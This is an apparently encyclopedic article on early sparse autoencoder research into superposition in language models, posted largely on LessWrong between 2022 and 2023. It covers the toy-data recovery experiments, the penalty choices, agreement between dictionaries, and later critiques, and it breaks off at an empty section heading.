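# Early sparse autoencoder research on LessWrong, December 2022 to July 2023

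## The problem of superposition and the people who tried sparse autoencoders on it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals compute its outputs. Much of its early use on language models happened on LessWrong, a public forum where many AI safety researchers post. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* there and labelled it an interim research report. Over the next seven months they and a handful of others, chiefly Logan Riggs, Hoagy Cunningham and Robert Huben, repeated the experiments, moved them to small language models and looked for ways to tell whether the parts they found were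 really present in the network.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer of 2,048 neurons produces 2,048 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

The obvious way to interpret such a layer is to go neuron by neuron and ask what kind of text makes each number go up. Sometimes this works. Often the neuron turns out to be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. (A monosemantic neuron would respond to one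 kind of thing only.)

So researchers look for directions instead of single neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. The activation vector is the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Riggs gives a real example in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023). At the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w", the activation vector breaks down into 4 times a feature for the letter "w" plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name. Most other features have a strength of zero.

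Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to each other. Each neuron would then help represent many features, which would explain why so many neurons look polysemantic.

A layer with two neurons shows how this could work. Its activation vectors are points in a plane, which can hold three features 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). All three features change the first neuron's value, and both B and C change the second's, so neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. But if only one feature is ever active at a time, every data point falls on one of three rays from the origin, and the two neurons' values are enough to identify the active feature and its strength. For example, the point (−1, 1.73) can only be B at strength 2.

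Superposition causes errors, called interference, when features are active together. If A and B are both active at strength 1, a later layer that measures A by projecting onto A's direction gets 0.5 instead of 1, because B points partly the other way. Interference is a small problem when features are rarely active together, and a smaller one in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, showed that superposition can arise by itself during training if the features useful to a network are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

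### Why sparsity makes the task possible

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard tool for finding important directions in data, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In N dimensions it can return at most N directions, because each must be at right angles to all the others. In the plane above, it can return only two directions for three features, and it may not recover even two of the features. If A, B and C are equally common and equally strong, the data vary by the same amount in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good PCA solution. The interim report says that many of the best-known methods of extracting features share this limit of N directions.

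Suppose the features are the columns of a matrix *F* with *n* rows (the dimensions) and *h* columns (the features), and their strengths are a list *x* of *h* numbers. The activation vector is then *y* = *Fx*. The difficulty is that when *h* is larger than *n*, infinitely many lists *x* give the same *y*. In the plane, A, B and C add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't move the point. For example, B at strength 2 is the same point as A at 1, B at 3 and C at 1.

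Sparsity rules out the extra solutions. Suppose strengths are never negative and at most *k* of them are nonzero. For *k* = 1, the solution is unique as long as no two features lie along the same line. For larger *k*, it is unique if any 2*k* of the feature directions are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), because two solutions with *k* active features each can differ in at most 2*k* strengths. The interim report's artificial data had 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and random directions easily meet this condition.

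Even when the answer is unique, it can be hard to compute. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact version of the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general. The argument so far has also taken *F* as known, but in a real network the researcher has only the activation vectors. If one feature is active at a time, the points form three rays that show the directions. If two are active at once, the points spread out over the plane, and the researcher has to infer the directions from how the points are distributed. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, is the task of finding both the directions and the strengths from the data alone, assuming that each data point is a sum of only a few directions.

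### An old problem and a simple network

Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s, in work on the visual cortex. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They used it on all layers at once of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) could name only a few earlier works that had learned sparse dictionaries from trained models, including Yun's and the interim report.

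*Toy Models of Superposition* directly prompted this work by setting out three ways to get at features hidden by superposition: build models without it, apply dictionary learning to models that have it, or combine the two. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried dictionary learning, although by the end of their report the resources it required had made building models without superposition look "increasingly attractive" to them. Anthropic later gave up on building such models. Bricken and colleagues explain why using an example with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition, so removing superposition would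 not by itself have made neurons readable.

The interim report used one of the simplest algorithms for dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector and computes a layer of hidden values, usually more of them than the vector has dimensions, with any negative value set to zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per hidden value, each scaled by that value. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the total of the hidden values. The penalty on that total, called the L1 penalty, drives most hidden values to zero. After training, the researcher reads the directions from the decoder, the part of the network that rebuilds the vector, and uses them as the dictionary.

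That procedure does not reward an autoencoder for finding directions that the language model itself uses. An autoencoder could in principle rebuild activation vectors well from directions that mean nothing. Researchers can check for this with artificial data because they know which features they put in, but they have no such list for a language model. Most of the posts that followed tried to find a substitute for one.

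### The posts, December 2022 to July 2023

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did the first work at Conjecture, an AI safety company that then had a policy of publishing quick, scrappy results. They acknowledged that their report was unpolished and said they were sharing it early so that others could start extracting features as soon as possible. They left out the code to save effort, but promised to include it in any final version.

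In April 2023 the three posted *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, which linked to ten slides titled *Minor sparse coding update*. They had done most of the work in January and February and had found little time for the project since. By June all three had left Conjecture, and the original code was still proprietary.

On 2 June two outsiders, Cunningham and Riggs, posted *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication of the experiments on artificial data, and put their code on GitHub for anyone to test and extend. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné, who was working on faster ways to initialise the autoencoders, gave them some of the code that generates the artificial data. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* followed two weeks later, and then Huben's *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, Riggs's post on the 600 features,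 and Cunningham's *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*.

| Date | Post | Authors | Data or model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2022 | Interim report | Sharkey, Braun, Millidge | Artificial data; a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters | Can a sparse autoencoder recover features known in advance, and how could one tell on a real model? |
| 30 April 2023 | *A small update* | Sharkey, Braun, Millidge | Artificial data with more superposition; a six-layer transformer with a 16-dimensional residual stream | Do real and artificial data look more alike when the model is tiny? |
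| 2 June 2023 | *Toy Models* replication | Cunningham, Riggs | Artificial data | Does the first result hold up in open code? |
| 16 June 2023 | *Small Transformers* replication | Cunningham, Riggs | A six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream | Do dictionaries of different sizes contain the same features? |
| 22 June 2023 | *Features are bimodal* | Huben | Dictionaries trained on a language model | Do features divide into those that recur between dictionaries and those that don't? |
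| 5 July 2023 | *600+ Monosemantic Features* | Riggs | Pythia-70M, one MLP (feed-forward) layer | Do recurring features each have a single meaning? |
| 17 July 2023 | *AutoInterpretation* | Cunningham | Pythia-70M, residual stream and one MLP layer | Do learned features score better on automatic interpretation than rival methods? |

Pythia-70M, the model in the last two rows, comes from EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing its models openly. EleutherAI also provided computing time and hosted the project's discussions on Discord, where readers of the posts were welcome to contribute. Cunningham wrote the July post as a member of the summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors.

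In mid-June Cunningham and Riggs asked readers for a few thousand dollars to pay a language model to interpret features. Each query cost about 20 cents, and they needed hundreds of features for each method they wanted to compare. A month later Cunningham thanked OpenAI for GPT-4 credits.

### From the posts to the papers, and who followed whom

The open project became the paper by Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Riggs, Huben and Sharkey, with Sharkey as supervisor. They first submitted it on 15 September 2023. Six days later, in *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, Riggs and Ewart wrote that the work behind it had taken four months. The paper appeared the next year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with Huben as first author and Riggs under the name Logan Smith. Cunningham and colleagues write that the interim report motivated their work and that they build on it.

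Accounts differ on how much the interim report influenced Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023. Three days later, Huben wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams "follow the lead" of the interim report, but added that he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues call their autoencoder similar to Sharkey's, but they say the interim reports "independently investigated" the approach in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which would make Anthropic's own 2022 paper the source of both lines of work.

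The best evidence is a comment under the interim report that predates both statements. In it, an Anthropic researcher said that a group there had recently been working on very similar things, and was also training autoencoders by gradient descent to do sparse coding. Anthropic had no results to show at the time. The researcher also listed what the group had not tried, including all three of the report's methods for judging the right dictionary size without knowing the true features. So Anthropic probably had the basic idea on its own, but the report still contained things that were new to it.

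The two groups were also in contact. The interim report thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first-named author of Anthropic's paper, for comments, and by June 2023 Bricken had replicated the toy experiments at Anthropic. The designs don't establish whether Anthropic's work was independent. Anthropic's autoencoder read an MLP layer and used separate weights for encoding and decoding, as the interim report's had done, whereas Cunningham and colleagues, the acknowledged successors to the interim report, worked mainly on the residual stream and used the same weights for both. "Independently" seems a fair description of how the idea arose, but a less fair one of the work over the next ten months.

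In a later retrospective comment on the interim report, Sharkey estimated that the post probably gave Anthropic's research agenda on superposition between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months of progress that it would not otherwise have made. This is Sharkey's guess about their own work, with no calculation behind it, but even the high end is modest, which is consistent with another group already using the same method. Sharkey also thought that two teams being able to explore the method in parallel partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing early, which had been criticized.

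## Tests on artificial data with known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge began Conjecture's interim report with a test on artificial data. The test was favourable to the method because every data point was a sum of a few fixed directions, and nobody knows whether that is true of a language model's activations.

### The data and the autoencoder

Sharkey and colleagues used 512 random vectors of length 1 in a 256-dimensional space as the ground truth features. To make each data point, they chose about five features, multiplied each by a random number between 0 and 1, and added up the results. A data point might be 0.8 of one feature plus 0.3 of another plus smaller amounts of three more. The autoencoder received only the sum, as a list of 256 numbers.

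Each feature had its own probability of being active, and these probabilities fell exponentially down the list of features. They were then rescaled so that an average of five features were active per data point. The features were also meant to be correlated, but this part of the design went wrong.

In their notation, *x* is the data point, *h* its number of dimensions (256), *G* the number of true features (512) and *J* the number of hidden values in the autoencoder. (So *x* no longer stands for the strengths, as it did in *y* = *Fx*.) The encoder computes

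c = ReLU(Wx + b)

where *W* is a matrix of weights with *J* rows and *h* columns, *b* is a list of *J* constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden value in *c* is therefore a measurement of the data point along one direction, plus a constant, with anything below zero dropped. The decoder multiplies *c* by *D*, a matrix whose *J* columns are the learned directions, to give the reconstruction *Dc*. Each column must have length 1. Without that rule, training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking the hidden values and lengthening the directions to match.

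Training minimizes the loss

L = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) |c|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the dimensions. In the second term, |c| is the sum of the hidden values and α is the L1 penalty coefficient, which the researcher chooses. The loss does not include the true features.

The biases are important because they suppress false readings caused by other features. Suppose one hidden unit measures the data along a true feature that is inactive. The five active features each point slightly towards or away from it, with a typical cosine of 1/16 in 256 dimensions, and together they produce a false reading of about 0.08, positive or negative. A bias of −0.25 removes nearly all such readings, but the unit then also misses its own feature at strengths below 0.25.

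To score a dictionary, the authors used mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

F_g is the *g*-th true feature and D_j is the *j*-th learned direction. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The score is the average, over all true features, of each feature's highest cosine with any learned direction. A perfect dictionary scores 1 regardless of the order of its features. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.2.

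### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 hidden units, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely for any α between about 0.03 and 0.3. At lower values, too many hidden units were active, and the directions could be wrong even when the reconstruction was excellent. A low reconstruction error therefore does not prove that the autoencoder has recovered the true features. At higher values, too few units were active, and eventually none were.

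Recovery was also nearly complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size, though it declined slowly as they grew. This result is weaker than it sounds because MMCS counts only the best match for each true feature. A dictionary of 4,096 directions could contain 512 correct ones and 3,584 useless ones and still score 1. The authors noted that the score also ignores redundant copies.

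They had not expected the method to work this well. They thought it plausible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the data from some other set of directions, and a couple of researchers they consulted had not foreseen the result either. They cited a proof that L1 minimization can recover sparse combinations of features, from chapter 3 of John Wright and Yi Ma's textbook *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models*, but it covers the case where the directions are already known and only the strengths are missing. Work by Whittington and colleagues from 2022 was closer to the experiment. It showed that autoencoders recover true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negative hidden values.

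An appendix to the interim report covers denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct clean data from inputs with added noise. These also recovered the true features, on simpler data where the features were equally frequent. The researchers had hoped that a little noise would widen the range of workable penalties, but it had little effect. They left noise out because the noise level needed finer tuning than α did and the scores were usually very slightly worse.

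Cunningham and Riggs repeated the experiments and got the same main result. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions a replication by Adam Shai, in addition to the one at Anthropic.

Pierre Peigné used the same kind of data to try to speed up training. The original autoencoders began training from directions at right angles to each other, as far as the space allowed. Peigné began from actual data points instead, reasoning that each already contains a few true features. (A sum of five features with random strengths has a cosine of roughly 0.65 with the strongest of them.) In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, posted in September 2023, Peigné reported that this raised the MMCS at the start of training from under 0.30 to about 0.65. But beyond an MMCS of 0.95 the original starting directions were always faster, probably because a random sample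 of data points contains few examples of the rare features. Starting from deliberately chosen unusual data points sped up reaching 0.99 by up to about 10%, but the gains varied erratically with the settings, and Peigné warned readers not to take too much from them.

### Two problems with the penalty

The interim report's plots of score against α and dictionary size had a conspicuous diagonal edge, because recovery broke down at a larger α when the dictionary was larger. The report described this as a real complication, since researchers would have to search over both settings at once.

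The loss divides the penalty by the dictionary size, *J*, so each unit of hidden activity adds α/*J* to the loss, and a bigger dictionary gets a weaker penalty at the same α. At *J* = 512 and α = 0.1, the penalty per unit is about 0.0002. At *J* = 4,096 it is an eighth of that, and α has to rise to 0.8 to restore it. Points with equal α/*J* therefore lie on a diagonal line when α and *J* are plotted on logarithmic axes.

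In December 2022 a reader argued that adding useless entries to a dictionary shouldn't change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, unless there was a bug or the loss was divided by the number of dimensions. Sharkey confirmed the division and defended it at the time as a way to keep the two settings independent. In June 2023 the replication on small transformers dropped the division, and the diagonals became vertical lines, meaning that one α worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey called the choice "pretty silly of me" in the later retrospective comment. The error made good settings harder to find, but it doesn't undermine the recovery result, because some autoencoders did recover the features with the penalty that was actually applied.

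The other problem is that the L1 penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, even when the autoencoder has found exactly the right feature. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature with a true strength of 2, and the loss is (2 − *x*)² + |*x*|, where *x* is the estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(2 − *x*) + 1 = 0, so the loss is lowest at *x* = 1.5. A reader worked out this example in reply to Sharkey's retrospective, which had predicted that sparse autoencoders would systematically undershoot.

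In the toy experiment, the same calculation gives a shortfall of α/4 for a feature that is active alone. That is under 0.01 at α = 0.03. At α = 0.3 it is 0.075, or 15% of the average strength, and features weaker than 0.075 would vanish. The MMCS plots could not have shown this because cosine similarity compares only directions, not lengths. Later designs tried to remove the shortfall. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision about which features are active from the estimate of their strengths. TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty and keep only the *k* largest hidden values.

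### How far the data resembled a network

Readers of the interim report mostly accepted the result and questioned the data. Several of their objections were good ones.

One criticism was that the data had only twice as many features as dimensions, far fewer than a real network might have. Sharkey agreed that strongly interfering features were the right case to study and probably explained much of the mismatch with the language model. Peigné's experiments partly addressed this criticism by including a case with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, where the autoencoders still reached an MMCS above 0.95.

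Another reader pointed out that the strengths of all the features were drawn from the same range, and asked why one should expect that of a network. Sharkey replied that there was no principled reason. He and his coauthors also noted that their random directions had both negative and positive coordinates, whereas the MLP activations they later studied are mostly positive.

The most damaging objection came from a reader, who noticed that the interim report's method for correlating features correlated only their probabilities. The method drew one sample from a correlated distribution and used it to set how often each feature occurred. Two features might both be common, but once their probabilities were fixed, the presence of one in a data point did not make the other any more or less likely. Sharkey conceded the point and added that features in language models almost certainly do tend to activate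 together. The interim report had therefore tested recovery only for features that occur independently.

A reader suggested a control in which the autoencoder would be trained on data with no sparse features, such as random points in a square, to see whether it would still produce convincing features. Nobody in the discussion had run this test, and Sharkey was also curious to see the result.

### Features that occur together

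Independence matters because the L1 penalty can favour a wrong dictionary when features occur together. Suppose every data point has one colour (red or blue) and one shape (circle or square), with the four features at right angles to each other. A red circle is then "red" at strength 1 plus "circle" at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single direction halfway between the two reproduces the same point at strength √2, about 1.41. Four combined directions, one for each kind of object, therefore reconstruct the data as well as the four true features do, with a lower L1 penalty. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a LessWrong post from March 2024, reported this failure. Riggs replied that the interim report's larger experiment had recovered its features well, but the post's side of the exchange raised a fair worry that a few strongly correlated features might still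 fail in a large experiment without noticeably lowering the average. If 10 of 512 features had a best cosine of only 0.7 and the rest were perfect, the MMCS would still be 0.994.

The same arithmetic applies to hierarchies. Every dog is an animal, so a "dog" feature is active only when "animal" is. With the true features, the sparsity penalty is 2 for a dog and 1 for any other animal. If the dictionary instead contains "animal" and a combined "dog and animal" direction, the penalty falls to 1.41 for a dog and stays at 1 for other animals. The learned "animal" feature then stays off for dogs, so anyone who treats it as an animal detector will be wrong about dogs. David Chanin and colleagues named this failure "feature absorption" in 2024.

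Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that better training would not fix this problem. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty must meet, which imply that no optimal feature is active only when another is. A true "dog" feature breaks that rule, but independent sparse features are stable whatever the angles between them. This is consistent with the interim report's success, which is therefore little evidence about features that come in hierarchies.

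A harder test in March 2024 used a trained network. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, and researchers already knew that simple linear classifiers could read the state of the board from its activations. A sparse autoencoder found only 9 of 180 board-state features. Another group reported extremely similar results across various dictionary sizes and penalties. The test was somewhat unfair to the method, since every square is always either empty or occupied by one of the players, so dozens of these features are active at every move. Still, the autoencoders missed most of the features that were known to be there.

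### When recovery succeeds

Artificial tests from 2025 and 2026 are much harder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier tests, including Sharkey's, had used only about twice as many features as dimensions. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and trained four newer types of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost no features; one of them matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

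Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested almost the original design, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, on 256 features in 64 dimensions. Full recovery required every feature to have its own learned direction, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two. None of 200 training runs achieved this. Nor did any of 3,300 more runs with a faster training procedure, though a third of those had dictionaries too small to succeed. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, but in the main runs the hidden values were at least ten times denser than the true strengths. Doubling the training time made no difference.

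The penalties in the two experiments were not comparable, so this result does not necessarily contradict the interim report. Plascencia's ran from 0.0001 to 0.01. The interim report's workable range would be roughly 0.02 to 0.2 in the same units, after adjusting for Plascencia's features being three times as strong on average. All of Plascencia's penalties were therefore below that range, where Sharkey and colleagues had also seen good reconstruction without recovery of the true features. A weak penalty may not be the full explanation, because the match with the true features was worse at Plascencia's strongest penalty than at the second strongest. Settling the question would require running the experiment with larger penalties.

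Interference also differed a great deal between these tests. One can estimate it by dividing the typical false reading on an inactive feature by the average strength of an active one. This ratio grows with the number of features active at once and shrinks with the number of dimensions. In the interim report, the typical false reading is 0.08 and the average strength is 0.5, so the ratio is about 0.16. The ratio is similarly low in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which reports that its training algorithm, GBA, recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, with three active at a time.

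| Test | Dimensions | True features | Active at once | Interference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | about 5 | 0.16 | Nearly full recovery |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 128 | 4,096 | 3 | 0.15 | Nearly full recovery |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | up to about 8 | up to 0.36 | No full recovery |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | about 0.5 | 99.9% with TopK, almost none with three others |

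The second row suggests that the number of features matters less than how many are active together. This is compatible with a theoretical result in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that autoencoders without an L1 penalty in general fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. One example in the paper uses three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Measuring along each direction gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three active features disappear. Still, interference can't fully explain the failures, because TopK succeeded on the same data where three other designs failed.

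The remaining difficulty may come from the encoder, which has to work out all the strengths in a single step. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such an encoder is probably too simple to find the solutions that recovery theory describes. But a more capable encoder can recover the features less accurately. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including correlations and hierarchies, and tried an encoder that picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next. It gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. The best autoencoder reached an F1 score, which combines missed features and false alarms, of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97, which shows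 that the data contained information the autoencoders failed to extract. The autoencoders' dictionaries had only 4,096 entries, too few for every feature, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that size on purpose because they expect any dictionary for a real language model to be too small as well.

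## Agreement between dictionaries trained on small language models

The score that measured recovery on artificial data requires a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers still have to choose a penalty and a dictionary size, so in its interim report Conjecture looked for measurements that don't require knowing the features but that, on artificial data, identified the settings where recovery had succeeded.

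### Three substitutes for known features

One measurement was the number of dead neurons, which on artificial data meant hidden neurons that had not activated in the last 500 batches. Almost none died while the dictionary was no larger than the true set of features, but some did once the dictionary or the penalty became too large. One could therefore estimate the right dictionary size by enlarging the dictionary until dead neurons appear. The largest settings without dead neurons were 512 entries, the correct size, and α = 0.177, a penalty within the workable range.

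Sharkey and colleagues also measured how the losses change as the sparsity penalty rises. On artificial data, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat over a range of penalties and then jumped. The sparsity loss also had a flat stretch before it fell to zero, and recovery was good where the two stretches overlapped. A dictionary that is too small has no flat stretch, because any pressure towards sparsity damages its reconstructions. The team combined the two losses in a single plot that was hard to read, and by April 2023 they had marked the method "deprecated". Sharkey blamed the way they had combined the losses and saw no theoretical reason to abandon the idea.

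Agreement between dictionaries was the measurement that mattered most later. The team trained dictionaries of different sizes from different random starting points and computed the MMCS between them, using the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. They argued that two dictionaries that have both found the true features must match, whereas two that have failed will probably differ, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways.

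Suppose there are 512 true features. Two dictionaries of 512 entries each should agree almost perfectly. If the smaller dictionary has only 256 entries, the team expected it to learn blends of correlated features, or only the most common features, and to score lower. If the smaller has 512 entries and the larger has 1,024, the score should stay high, because the larger one's surplus entries are not the best match for any entry in the smaller one. If both have more than 512, the smaller one's surplus entries have no proper counterparts and lower the average. The score should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has as many entries as there are true features, and the team reported that it did.

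Robert Huben read the same plot differently in June 2023. Agreement seemed to Huben to be highest at half the true size, with α around 0.18. Huben guessed that a dictionary that is too small learns true features in order of frequency, so all its entries are correct and have matches in a larger dictionary. If so, researchers can't use agreement to find how many features there are, though they might still use it to find which of the learned ones are real.

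Later experiments partly fit both views. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) gave autoencoders 80 dictionary entries for 800 equally common features. Separate runs agreed only moderately, scoring 0.60 on a version of MMCS that matches each feature only once. When some features were more common than others, the autoencoders used more of the dictionary for the common ones and recovered them better, which is close to what Huben had guessed.

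### The first language model and the 100,000 features

Conjecture's team had trained its 31-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia text. The model had a residual stream of 256 dimensions and MLP layers of 1,024 neurons. The team trained autoencoders with up to 102,400 entries on the MLP activations. The results for the second layer, which they considered roughly typical, looked quite different from those on artificial data.

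Even the largest dictionaries had no dead neurons. The combined loss dropped sharply at about 1,024 entries and had a flat region near 32,000, but no clear peak. The layer is also 1,024 wide, so the drop may only mark the size at which a dictionary can span the whole space. The MMCS between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4.

If dead neurons appear once a dictionary has more entries than there are features, the absence of dead neurons in a dictionary with 102,400 entries implies more than 100,000 features. The team divided this number by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream and got 400 features per dimension. But the autoencoders worked on MLP activations, which have 1,024 dimensions, so the comparable figure is 100, fifty times the ratio in the artificial data. The team thought such a large number of features might not be surprising, because the model's vocabulary alone had 50,304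 tokens.

The estimate has more serious problems than the division. The rule about dead neurons came from autoencoders that had recovered the true features, and the low agreement suggested that these autoencoders had not. Dividing the penalty by the dictionary size may also have kept neurons from dying, since it made the penalty 200 times weaker with 102,400 entries than with 512. The team itself mentioned noise in the data as another possible reason.

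The report called this "very weak, tentative evidence", but warned that, if the figure was right, extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats. Sharkey thought it might have been better to leave out either the figure or the language-model results.

Sharkey also came to strongly suspect that the autoencoders were undertrained. The team had stored about 15 million activation vectors, and large dictionaries take longer to converge. The losses had roughly levelled off, but the report had already raised the possibility that the features had not converged. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found this gap between reconstruction and features in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. They compared autoencoders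 trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With a ReLU encoder, 28% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens and 47% after 50 million. With BatchTopK, a newer design, the share rose from 2% to 29%. Reconstruction was close to the reference throughout. Undertraining is therefore a credible explanation for at least some of the disagreement in 2022.

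### What a score of 0.4 means

How bad an MMCS of 0.4 is depends on how well unrelated directions would match by chance. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. The MCS is the largest of many such cosines. If each cosine has probability *p* of falling below some value, the probability that all *M* do is *p* to the power *M*. The largest of *M* is therefore usually near the value that one draw in *M* exceeds.

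In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/32, or 0.031. One normal draw in 102,400 exceeds 4.27 standard deviations, so a random direction's best match among 102,400 others is about 0.13. Conjecture's 0.4 is three times that and nearly 13 standard deviations above zero, so the dictionaries had something in common.

However, the similarity between the dictionaries may have come from the average MLP activation rather than from shared features. MLP activations are mostly positive, so their average is not zero. The decoder had no constant term to represent this average, so the dictionary had to represent it. If every learned direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the average and was otherwise random, the MMCS would be about 0.4 even if the dictionaries shared no features.

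The average is also ambiguous, since a score of 0.4 could mean that every feature had a mediocre match, or that 31% had perfect matches and the rest were at chance. Readers of the interim report asked to see the whole distribution for this reason. An answer came six months later, but it was based on a different model.

### Smaller models

To make the problem easier, Sharkey and colleagues next used a smaller transformer. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and its MLP layers had 64 neurons. They also made the artificial data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two and feature frequencies that fell off as a power law. The plots for the two kinds of data looked much more alike than before. The team "very, very tentatively" put the number of features in the third layer at between 512 and 1,024. After labelling a sample, they estimated that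 about 600 were easy to name.

That is 8 to 16 features per neuron, far below the earlier 100. The team suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch, but the new experiment didn't isolate that cause because the language model and the artificial data had both changed. Either change could have made the plots more similar. Chance agreement is also much higher in a narrow layer. In 64 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 1,024 others scores almost 0.4, about the highest score the first model had reached.

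Cunningham and Riggs repeated this work in June on a transformer with a residual stream of 32 dimensions and MLP layers of 128 neurons. It took about nine hours to train on four consumer graphics cards and was a poor language model. Its loss of 5.13 is typically equivalent to choosing the next token from about 170 equally likely ones. They confirmed the main results from the slides and plotted the distribution of MCS that readers had wanted.

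The similarity between each feature and its closest match in a larger dictionary clustered near 1 and around 0.3, with few values in between. Most features in a 512-entry dictionary had nearly identical matches in larger dictionaries. Most features in a 2,048-entry dictionary had no such match, although the number that did was larger than in the 512-entry dictionary. Many of the unmatched features were never active. A low average similarity could therefore hide a large set of features that recurred almost exactly.

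The evidence on undertraining was mixed. The MMCS kept rising with more training, but so slowly that Cunningham and Riggs couldn't tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge. The number of features with an MCS above 0.9 grew more noticeably. They suggested freezing the features that had converged and disturbing the others so that they might converge too.

They also checked whether each feature was concentrated in a few neurons, as some accounts of MLP layers predict. They used the Simpson diversity index, which gives an effective number of neurons, from 1 if a feature involves a single neuron to 128 if it involves all of them equally. The recurring features averaged about 85, compared with 83 for features without partners and 82 for random directions. Apart from two outliers, the recurring features were therefore spread across most of the layer and could not have been found by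 examining neurons one at a time.

### Recurring and non-recurring features

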